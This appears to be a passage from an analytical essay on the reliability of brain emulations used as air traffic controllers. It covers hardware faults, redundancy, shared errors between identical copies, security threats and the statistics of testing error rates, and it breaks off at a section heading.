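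The best evidence on how often these faults would interrupt an emulation comes from AI training, which uses similar numbers of GPUs and can be stopped entirely by a single failed GPU. Meta's Llama 3 training job had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 3.1 hours on average, even though each GPU accounted for only one interruption in nearly six years. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, an emulation running on 20,000 would be interrupted every 2.5 hours, or about three times in an eight-hour shift.

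Some other figures are higher than this and some are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At the usual eight GPUs per server, 20,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every four hours. The paper also gives an expected failure rate of one every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to one every 90 minutes at 20,000. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a much worse Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, an emulation on 20,000 GPUs would stop every 24 minutes.

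Meta's engineers have made processor faults rarer by isolating faulty GPUs. These faults used to be the main cause of interruptions but now account for 7 per cent of them. Memory faults are now the largest group, at 23 per cent, which is bad for emulations because they need so many GPUs mainly for the memory.

A slow GPU can be harder to deal with than one that has failed. During Llama 3's training, a single GPU that still worked but lagged could hold up thousands of others, and engineers found such GPUs hard to detect. If a lagging GPU slowed an emulated air traffic controller to 80 per cent of human speed, pilots would seem to talk too fast and the controller's replies would come late. An emulation that could normally run faster than a human would be much less vulnerable to this.

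### How long the controller would be gone

Engineers prepare for crashes by saving checkpoints of a job's state at intervals, so that they can restart it from the latest one. For an emulation, a checkpoint is a snapshot, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time. Engineers also keep spare machines. The job that *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes had four spare servers for 60 working ones. Spares in the same proportion would add about $2,700 an hour to an emulation's costs.

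Spare hardware shortens an emulation's absence after a fault but does not prevent it. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on nearly 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, including about 200 seconds to reconnect the GPUs to each other. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, so an emulation that needed fewer GPUs might return sooner, though the first calculation after a restart can take minutes. During a ten-minute outage in air traffic control, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close 160 nautical miles.

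The returning controller would also have to catch up on what happened after its last snapshot. It could do this from recordings, faster than any human controller could. If it came back 15 minutes behind and replayed the radio and radar recordings at five times normal speed, it would be up to date in a little under four minutes.

A training job can tolerate such gaps. Meta's training run for Llama 3 made progress more than 90 per cent of the time, which is very good for training, but a controller who was missing for 10 per cent of an eight-hour shift would be gone for 48 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall after a failure to three minutes by dividing the job among replicas, each with a complete model, so that when one failed the others could continue. An employer who did this for an emulation would have to pay for at least one more complete set of machines.

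The strictest version is lockstep running, in which several sets perform the same calculations on the same inputs and compare results at every step. If two sets disagree, the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which. With three sets, the two that agree can outvote a faulty one. All the sets have to calculate in the same order and use the same random numbers, because chaos in the brain model would magnify any rounding difference between them. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several optimisations to make their calculations repeatable, so lockstep could make the emulation slower as well as more expensive.

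The table below shows how extra sets could improve the controller's availability, assuming each set runs for an average of 2.5 hours between crashes, takes ten minutes to rejoin the others and fails independently of them. The controller is absent only when every set is down.

| Sets of 20,000 GPUs | Cost per hour | Average time between absences | Total absence per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | 2.7 hours | 23 days |
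| 2 | $80,000 | 21 hours | 34 hours |
| 3 | $120,000 | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 4 | $160,000 | 114 days | 8 minutes |

Speeding up recovery would be a better use of resources than adding a fourth set. If a crashed set could rejoin within a minute, three sets would go about two years between absences. These are best-case estimates, since a power cut or a software bug could stop every set at once.

People can also suddenly become unable to work, for example after a heart attack, and SPAR-H gives an unfit worker an error probability of 1 on any task. If one controller in 100 collapsed at work each year and each worked 1,600 hours a year, there would be one collapse per 160,000 hours worked. An emulation on a single set of GPUs would fail 60,000 times as often, and one on four sets about 60 times as often. However, its outages would be short and an alarm could report them immediately, whereas a person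 working alone at night might be unconscious for some time before anyone noticed.

### Wrong results with no alarm

Six of the Llama 3 interruptions came from silent data corruption, a rate equivalent to about one a week on 20,000 GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models, and adds that heavy workloads can expose defects that factory tests miss. These figures include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Failures without a clear signal seem fairly common. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance counted 38,236 explicit failures over three months and 5,948 implicit ones, in which the system got worse without reporting a fault.

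A mind might tolerate most small errors of this kind. Ion channels in real neurons open and close at random, and synapses often fail to pass on a signal, yet people still think well. One wrong signal among billions should matter no more in an emulation than in a brain.

The size of an error depends on which bit changes. In the standard 64-bit format, 52 bits hold a number's digits and 11 hold its exponent, which sets its scale. If a synapse has a strength of 0.5, flipping the last of the 52 bits changes that strength by about one ten-quadrillionth, while flipping the first bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 308 digits. Salpekar and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which 32 neighbouring values out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. They traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to just seven servers, and finding each cause took between several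 hours and several days.

An emulation's program could catch enormous errors by rejecting connection strengths that no real synapse could have. Plausible errors that persist are more dangerous. If a defective chip makes its 4.3 million neurons slightly too excitable, the errors all push activity in the same direction, so they do not cancel out as random noise does. The update rules then alter the synapses in response, and the next snapshot saves those changes, so replacing the chip would not repair the mind. Engineers could limit the damage by spreading neighbouring neurons across many chips, but the chips would then have to exchange more signals.

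The wiring list, which stores the number of the receiving neuron for every synapse, is also vulnerable. One flipped bit in a stored number would send that synapse's signals to the wrong neuron from then on. The brain's tolerance of noise does not protect against errors outside it. If a fault changes an altitude on the emulation's radar display from 11,000 feet to 10,000, a healthy mind will act on the wrong figure.

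Salpekar and colleagues look for faulty servers by running the same calculation on each and comparing the answers. An emulation's operator could test servers in rotation while spares took over their work. The operator would also need to keep old snapshots of the emulation, in case a fault had corrupted the recent ones. Storing each snapshot would cost about $70,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices.

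### Theft, tampering and coercion

Unlike a random hardware fault, an attack can be timed to do the most harm. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but expect it to destabilise world politics if thieves can take that time easily. Open research would make emulation safer if defenders can secure the computers, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards the first view and tentatively recommend open-source software.

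Stolen computing time matters to employers as well as to people concerned with catastrophe, because a thief who steals a snapshot of an emulation also needs machines to run it. As long as an emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, the thief would need a large data centre or secret access to someone else's. This obstacle would shrink as emulations became cheaper to run.

A thief who could run the copy would gain the controller's passwords and knowledge of procedures, and could also use the copy to rehearse attacks. A fraudster usually gets one attempt to deceive a human controller before she is on her guard. The thief could restart the stolen copy repeatedly, try a different lie or threat each time, and then use the most effective one on the working emulation. The rehearsals would become less reliable as the working emulation learned and diverged from the stolen snapshot. Restarting it from the same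 snapshot every day would prevent that divergence, which is a security argument against doing so.

Tampering is hard to detect in a running emulation because the emulation is supposed to change. An owner can check a stored snapshot for tampering with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. In a running emulation, a fingerprint cannot show whether a change came from experience, a faulty chip or an intruder. Identical copies run in lockstep in separate buildings could expose an intruder who altered only one copy, but not one who had altered the snapshot they all started from.

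Human air traffic controllers are open to bribery, blackmail and threats against their families. An emulation might have less use for a bribe, and its employer could restrict who talks to it. But a frightened human controller can go to the police after work, and her colleagues may notice that something is wrong. An attacker who stole a copy of an emulation and controlled its clock, senses and contacts could keep it from learning that it had left the control room. The attacker could also threaten to torture the stolen copy unless the working one cooperated. A tampered snapshot would put the same flaw into every control room that used it, whereas a bribed human controller can misdirect only the aircraft she is handling.

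## Copies that make the same mistake

If an emulation were copied into many control rooms, every copy would be prone to the same mistakes and would carry any flaw that an attacker had planted in the original. Safety-critical workplaces rely on a second person to catch the first one's errors. If both workers are copies of one mind, the second could miss the same errors as the first.

### One cause, two failures

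A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe might both miss a dangerous rise because a technician calibrated both wrongly, or because solids blocked the opening that feeds them. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call whatever exposes several safeguards to the same cause a "coupling factor". Their examples include the same design, software, procedures, staff and location. Two copies of an emulated controller would by definition share a design and software, and they would also share an education, habits and thirty years of memories.

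Running the copies on separate computers would protect against a crash but not against a misconception they all share, which is a design fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that even if components wear out independently, their design faults may not be independent.

The most widely used way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

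λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Beta (β) is the fraction of the component's failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that each such failure disables every similar component at once. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives beta values from 0.5 to 10 per cent, depending on the equipment and the precautions taken.

The same reasoning applies to people. If two workers each err with probability p, the chance that both err on the same task is roughly [(1 − β)p]² + βp. With p = 0.003 and β = 10 per cent, this is 0.000307, of which 0.0003 is due to shared causes. Adding a third worker would almost eliminate the remainder but would not reduce the 0.0003.

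### How much a checker is worth

THERP, the table-based method of estimating human error, handles the same problem with five levels of dependence between one action and the next. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the checker would fail if working independently. The last two columns assume that the worker and the checker each have an error probability of 0.003.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails once the worker has | Chance that both fail | Roughly one task in |
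|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.000009 | 111,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.00016 | 6,300 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.00044 | 2,300 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.0015 | 660 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.003 | 330 |

Even low dependence makes a joint failure nearly 18 times as likely as independence would. At complete dependence, the checker adds nothing.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)p, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The quantity a plays nearly the same role as beta, so moderate dependence corresponds to a beta of about 14 per cent and high dependence to 50 per cent. Analysts who choose these levels treat two people as more alike in their failures than the standard's checklist allows for two identical sensors.

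The values of a are guesses, though. THERP's developers gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure a, using student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. These figures are unreliable because each rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and listing only pairs with joint failures makes dependence look high. The figures also come from successive actions by one person rather than from a worker and a checker. Nobody has measured dependence between two people this way, let alone between two copies.

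Extra checkers also help less than one might expect. SPAR-H, a simplified relative of THERP, normally requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third. If the first checker has low dependence, the chance that an error gets past everyone is one in 6,300. Adding a second checker lowers it to one in 43,000, and adding a third lowers it to one in 86,000. If all four people were independent, the chance would be one in 12 billion.

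Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that this rule is for checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder. They add that dependence is likely when the two know and trust each other and do the check without a form. Two copies would know each other better than any human colleagues do, and one might find the other's reasoning convincing simply because she would have reasoned the same way.

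### Twenty-seven programs

The best evidence on whether separate minds make different mistakes comes from software. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write programs for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the combined system should fail far less often than any one of them.

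Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and checked their output against that of a program they had good reason to trust.

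Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson found shared faults across the two universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. They did not think the specification caused the faults either, and suggested that some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

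Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. One of the former students, Mark Joseph, added that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any joint failure.

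Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA group had not tested independence. A NASA-led team, which included one of Knight and Leveson's critics, then tested independence with 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one Avizienis favoured. The team reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

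Knight and Leveson were clearly right about independence. Joseph's point has some merit when a system can stop safely. A Swedish railway system runs two programs and turns the signals red whenever the programs disagree, so two different wrong answers do no harm. But this safeguard would help little with emulations, because two copies that misunderstand a situation in the same way are likely to give the same wrong answer.

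Voting did make Knight and Leveson's programs more reliable. On average, a single program failed on 0.0007 of cases and a group of three failed on 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the failures peculiar to one program, but a group in which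 two programs had the circle fault still got the cases affected by it wrong.

The students differed in age, education and experience, yet about half of their faults appeared in more than one student's work. Copies of one mind would share everything up to the moment of the snapshot. If the original had never understood that three points can line up in two ways, no copy would understand it either, and a hundred copies would all vote for the same wrong answer.

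Human colleagues are not independent either. The false gauge readings at Halden misled whole crews, each with several people who could have spotted the problem. The realistic comparison is between people who share some of their misunderstandings and copies who share nearly all of theirs.

### How copies could come to differ

Two copies would soon think different thoughts if the program gave each its own random numbers, because the noise in their brain models would make their attention wander at different moments. Copies running in lockstep, however, would all make the same slip at the same time.

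An employer could also give the copies different views of the work. One might talk to the pilots while the other watched only the radar display. Whaley and Kelly argue that good new information breaks dependence, whether it comes from an alarm, a colleague with a fresh perspective or a return from a toilet break. In their example, a shut-down reactor lost 2,000 gallons of coolant through a stuck valve, and the operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. If the operators had not believed the falling level reading, the pumps would eventually have started to strain and set off alarms, which Whaley and Kelly judge enough to make anyone think again. They therefore treat the operators' next task as independent of the first failure.

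An alarm like that should help copies about as much as it helps people. A subtler cue might help copies less, because an operator can explain it away, and two copies would tend to find the same explanation.

Finally, copies could spend months or years apart. Controllers who had worked in different airspace would have seen different emergencies, and one might have learned that a belief they once shared was false. But experience corrects only the misconceptions it contradicts, and neither copy is likely to have met a given rare situation, so they could still share mistaken beliefs about it.

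All of this should do much more to keep copies from making the same slip, in which a worker knows what to do but does something else, than to keep them from sharing a misunderstanding. Knight and Leveson's detailed examples fit this pattern, though they cover only four of the 45 faults found. The two faults they describe as uncorrelated were a forgotten assignment and a wrong letter in a formula, while the two they describe as correlated were failures to understand numerical precision and geometry. Whaley and Kelly make the same distinction for a single operator, who they say is more likely to err again after misreading the situation but not after a slip.

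How much a second copy helps depends heavily on whether the errors are slips or misunderstandings. Suppose a controller makes two slips and one misunderstanding per 1,000 decisions, and a second copy checks them. The second copy misses only three in 1,000 of the slips, because its attention lapses at other times, but it shares nine in ten of the misunderstandings. Out of a million decisions, 6 slips and 900 misunderstandings then get past both, so better concentration would hardly change the total.

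Copies would also share some slips. If habit made the first officer miss the Boeing 737's pressurisation switch, a copy would probably miss it too. Two copies that began a quiet watch together might lose concentration at about the same time. Starting their shifts an hour apart would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

### One excellent worker or many ordinary ones

A major advantage of copying is that an employer could test thousands of candidates, train the best one for as long as it took, and fill every post with copies. Hanson expects most of the workforce to be copies of a small number of highly productive people. Employers of ordinary people have to hire the hundredth-best applicant as well as the best, and pay to train both.

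Knight and Leveson's results show how much selecting the best programs could help. Groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 40 cases in a million, but six of the individual programs didn't fail at all. Anyone who could have identified one of those six would have done better to use it alone than to let three ordinary programs vote.

Identifying them would have been hard. All 27 programs had passed the 200-case test, and a program that failed as often as the worst one did would pass such a test about one time in seven. Experience was not a reliable guide either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. An employer choosing whom to copy would have the same difficulty. Ordinary tests would show who makes few everyday errors but give little evidence of who has a dangerous misconception about an emergency that comes once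 in a career.

When each worker acts alone, a fleet of identical copies makes far fewer of the frequent small errors. If the controller chosen for copying errs once in 1,000 decisions and an average one errs three times, copying removes two-thirds of the errors. The result can reverse when controllers work in pairs. Two copies of the chosen controller, at high dependence, would both err on about one decision in 2,000. Two average people would both err on one in 2,300 at moderate dependence, or one in 6,300 at low dependence. To match the two people, the copied controller would have to be about 3.4 times as reliable as average if the people's dependence is moderate, and 9.5 times if it is low.

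The case for variety among controllers is stronger when errors are rare but large. Suppose 1,000 control rooms each face a certain unusual emergency once a year. One controller in 100 has a misconception that would turn the emergency into an accident, and those who excel at routine work are as likely to have it as the others.

| Staffing of each room | Accidents a year with identical copies | Accidents a year with varied people |
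|---|---|---|
| One worker | 99% chance of none, 1% chance of 1,000 | About 10 |
| Two workers, where either can prevent the accident | 99% chance of none, 1% chance of 1,000 | 0.1 if independent, 1.5 at moderate dependence |

With one worker per room, people and copies both average ten accidents, but the copies either all have an accident or all avoid one. Adding a second person to each room cuts the average to 1.5 or less, while adding a second copy leaves it at ten.

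The figure of 1,000 is a worst case. If the emergencies came one at a time, investigators would probably find the misconception after the first accident or two, and the employer could retrain one copy and replace all the others with copies of it. A varied workforce can't learn so quickly, because correcting one person doesn't correct the other nine who share the mistake. But if the emergency reached every room on the same day, as the loss of a satellite navigation system might, the employer would have no time to retrain anyone. Even after a single accident, a cautious regulator might withdraw every copy at once and leave no one to control the traffic.

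The employer also could not prove beforehand that its copies would fail together rarely enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when they must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak.

A sensible compromise would be to copy the best worker for one seat in each room and someone with a different background for the other. The employer would still need only two excellent people, so this would keep most of the benefit of selection. However, the two emulations might still share a scanner, cell models and update rules, and an error in any of these could affect both. Using a second builder should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs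 written by different coding agents failed on exactly the same inputs. A human in the second seat would share neither the original's past nor the builder's mistakes, but she would help only if she kept checking a colleague who was almost always right.

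## How an emulation's error rate could be measured

An employer choosing between one excellent emulated controller and two ordinary people needs to know how often the emulation errs. Brains are so noisy that even an excellent emulation would sometimes handle the same traffic differently from its original, so an error rate can't be measured by counting every difference as a mistake.

### One extra spike

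Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of one extra spike in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that handles touch from the whiskers. An extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 more in the neurons it connects to, and detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. They calculated that this amplification makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, because so much noise would usually disrupt precise spike timing.

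A simulation experiment comes closer to what an examiner would do with an emulation. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, researchers simulated a small piece of cortex with all the random numbers fixed, so that two runs would normally be identical. When they added a single spike to one run, the two quickly diverged. Even a tiny current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect, and an emulation would contain far larger errors than that.

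Small differences between neurons can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) starts from the finding that stimulating one neuron in a rat's cortex can be enough to make the animal respond. An emulated air traffic controller and the person she was copied from might therefore resolve the same conflict by turning different aircraft, and both choices could be correct.

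Some parts of the brain are much less noisy than others. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the response often varied as little from one touch to the next as is mathematically possible. *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in a simulated cortex, where signals from the senses can overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike timing, although some variation remains. An examiner should therefore expect an emulation to match the original brain more closely when the brain is receiving a clear signal than when it is thinking something over.

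### Errors smaller than the noise

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, allows for this divergence. It is a sensible starting point but isn't strict enough for safety-critical work, because noise tends to average out and a modelling error may not. Suppose the noise in each neuron is 3 millivolts, and the builders have set every neuron in one visual area 1 millivolt too low. The noise hides the error in any single neuron, but averaging over 100 neurons with independent noise reduces the noise to 0.3 millivolts and leaves the error at 1 millivolt. A brain that relies on firing rates across many neurons would be vulnerable to such errors. The model's errors therefore need to be smaller than the noise left after averaging over all the neurons that contribute to a decision.

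An emulation should reproduce the distribution of the original person's actions. Suppose an air traffic controller could face the same two converging aircraft 10,000 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. She turns the first aircraft 7,000 times and the second 2,990 times, and overlooks the conflict 10 times. A faithful emulation of her would do each of these about as often, but in a different order.

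Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, apply similar reasoning to brain models in general. They argue that, for many questions, reproducing each sequence of spikes is neither possible nor the right test, and that a model can get individual spikes wrong but still reproduce how a population of neurons varies. They add that a detailed match can be inadequate if the model gets the statistic of interest wrong. For an employer, that statistic is the 10 conflicts overlooked. An emulation that overlooked 30 and turned the second aircraft 2,970 times would make three times as many serious errors, yet its overall distribution would be almost the same, with only 0.2 per cent of the total shifted from one outcome to another.

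### How a small loss of skill multiplies errors

Psychologists use a quantity called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well an observer can tell a signal from the background. It is the distance between the average impressions the two make, divided by the spread of those impressions. The controller whose attention declined during a long watch began with a d′ of 3. It would have fallen to 2 if converging aircraft had started to make a weaker impression on her.

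Suppose a controller's impressions follow a normal distribution and she sets her threshold for acting halfway between the two averages. Her probability of error is then:

Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a d′ of 6, she errs with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 decisions. If her emulation has lost a tenth of this ability, its d′ is 5.4 and its error probability is 0.0035, or about one in 290. Its accuracy has fallen only from 99.87 to 99.65 per cent, but it makes 2.6 times as many errors.

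| Original's d′ | Original's error rate | Error rate after losing a tenth of d′ | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 28 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 290 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 6,300 | 5.0 |

The same loss raises the error rate by a larger factor when the original was more reliable. An examiner might hardly notice it on a hard test that people often fail, but it could multiply errors several times on an easy task that people almost never get wrong, as in much of safety-critical work. The exact factors depend on assuming a normal distribution, which may not describe a controller's rarest impressions well.

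### Batteries of tests

Linssen and Koene propose comparing an emulation with its original on a large battery of tests. Some would examine the network itself, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others would be standard psychological tests, several of which bear on a controller's work:

| Test | What the person does | What a controller might use the ability for |
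|---|---|---|
| N-back | Says whether each item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier | Keeping track of several aircraft |
| Stroop | Names the colour of the ink in which a different colour word appears | Ignoring a misleading cue |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Works out a sorting rule from feedback, then notices when it changes | Dropping a wrong diagnosis |
| Paced Auditory Serial Addition | Adds numbers heard one after another | Calculating while listening to the radio |

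Linssen and Koene would add aptitude tests in the person's own field and questions about personal memories. They want the emulation's scores to match the original's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. An employer would be happy to hire an emulation that outscored its original, but should still ask why the scores differed, because whatever improved one score might have damaged something the tests did not measure.

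Because scanning destroys the brain, examiners would have to run every test on the original person beforehand. They would also need to repeat each test several times. If her N-back score varies by 5 points from day to day, a 4-point difference between her and the emulation could be ordinary variation.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Nobody knows which of the tests are essential, which overlap or what score would be good enough. Measuring reliability would also require many test items, because an emulation that got all 200 items right on an N-back test could still have an error rate of 1 in 67.

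Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests to measure how an emulation behaves with a body and how it responds to deliberate disturbances, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. Disturbances matter because many different models often fit recordings of an undisturbed brain equally well. Two models might reproduce a controller's brain activity on a quiet shift but react differently to an alarm.

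Examiners could also check the process that builds emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest making the most detailed reference model possible, then simplifying it step by step to see when its behaviour noticeably changes. They also suggest testing the reconstruction software on artificial brain tissue whose structure is already known. The program NETMORPH can grow virtual neurons and connect them. Engineers could cut the result into virtual slices, give these to the tracing software and count the connections it gets wrong.

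Artificial tissue would be good for measuring how many synapses the software misses and whether it misses them in clusters, but it would contain only the complications its designers had thought of. The reference model has a similar weakness, because a simplified version could match it perfectly and still share any errors in its update rules.

### How many trials

An examiner who wants to measure an emulation's error rate directly has to count its errors on the tasks the job involves. If the emulation errs with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that it makes no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An examiner who sees no errors in n trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials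 without an error.

An emulation would have to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. One with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would complete all 30,000 trials without an error only 5 per cent of the time. One that erred half as often would pass 22 per cent of the time, and even one that erred a tenth as often would pass only 74 per cent. An examiner could allow for bad luck by permitting one error, but would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

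Parity with people requires a comparison of two groups. Suppose people err on 0.003 of trials, and the examiner wants to show that the emulation's rate is at most 0.001 higher. The examiner accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing an emulation that is worse by the full 0.001, and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is exactly as good as people. The number of trials for each group is approximately:

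n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the human error rate, δ is the permitted difference, and the two numbers in brackets come from the 5 and 80 per cent figures. With p = 0.003 and δ = 0.001, n is about 37,000 trials per group. That δ would let the emulation make a third more errors than people, which a regulator might think too generous. Cutting δ to 0.0003 would raise n to about 411,000.

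The human trials would be much harder to get than the emulated ones. If each trial were an hour-long emergency, 37,000 of them would fill 23 working years of 1,600 hours. Even the American SACADA database of reactor operators has an average of only 13 performances per action. With an unlimited number of emulated trials, the examiner would still need about 18,500 human trials, because the human error rate would still be uncertain.

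Making the tasks harder could reduce the number of trials needed. If the original's d′ is 8, detecting a 10 per cent loss of d′ at the same 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power takes about 73,000 decisions per group, because both groups make so few errors. If the examiner makes the radar symbols fainter until the original's d′ falls to 4, it takes about 2,000. The examiner could then calculate how many more errors the loss would cause in normal conditions. This method is promising for finding a general weakening of perception or memory, but it would not reveal that an emulation had lost its knowledge of one emergency procedure. It also assumes that the loss is the same proportion of d′ in easy conditions as in hard ones.

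### One failure in a billion hours

Some aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how anyone could show that a computer system meets this requirement. By the rule of 3/n, an examiner would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies of an emulation, each running at five times human speed, would accumulate 5,000 hours of experience per hour of real time and finish in about 68 years. At $40,000 per copy for each hour of real time, the test would cost $24 trillion.

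In a NASA analysis, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could reach the target faster by correcting each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The faults that remain are always the ones that take longest to appear. An employer who retrained an emulation after each error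 would face the same problem, and the retraining might also introduce new errors.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice and the use of several different versions. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications needed. The difficulty is well known in industry. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

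Examiners can partly avoid the problem for jobs in which the worker is needed only occasionally. Suppose a reactor operator is needed only for a one-hour emergency that happens once a year. The examiner can skip the quiet hours and test only emergencies. One failure in a billion hours is then one failure in about 114,000 emergencies, and demonstrating that rate requires about 342,000 emergencies without a failure. A thousand copies running at five times human speed could complete these tests in 68 hours for about $2.7 billion, instead of the 68 years they would need if the quiet hours were included.

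That calculation makes the strong assumptions that the operator can do no harm in the quiet hours and that the simulated emergencies are like the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same shift in ordinary software. Fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. An examiner could skip much less when testing an air traffic controller, who makes decisions all day.

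An emulation that replaced one person, while a colleague and the usual alarms stayed in place, would need to match people's rate of each kind of error. Tens of thousands of trials per kind of error could test this. The emulation would not usually have to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because no human controller or pilot has done so. That much stricter standard would become relevant if an employer also removed the colleague and the alarms.

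### The same worker and the same event, many times

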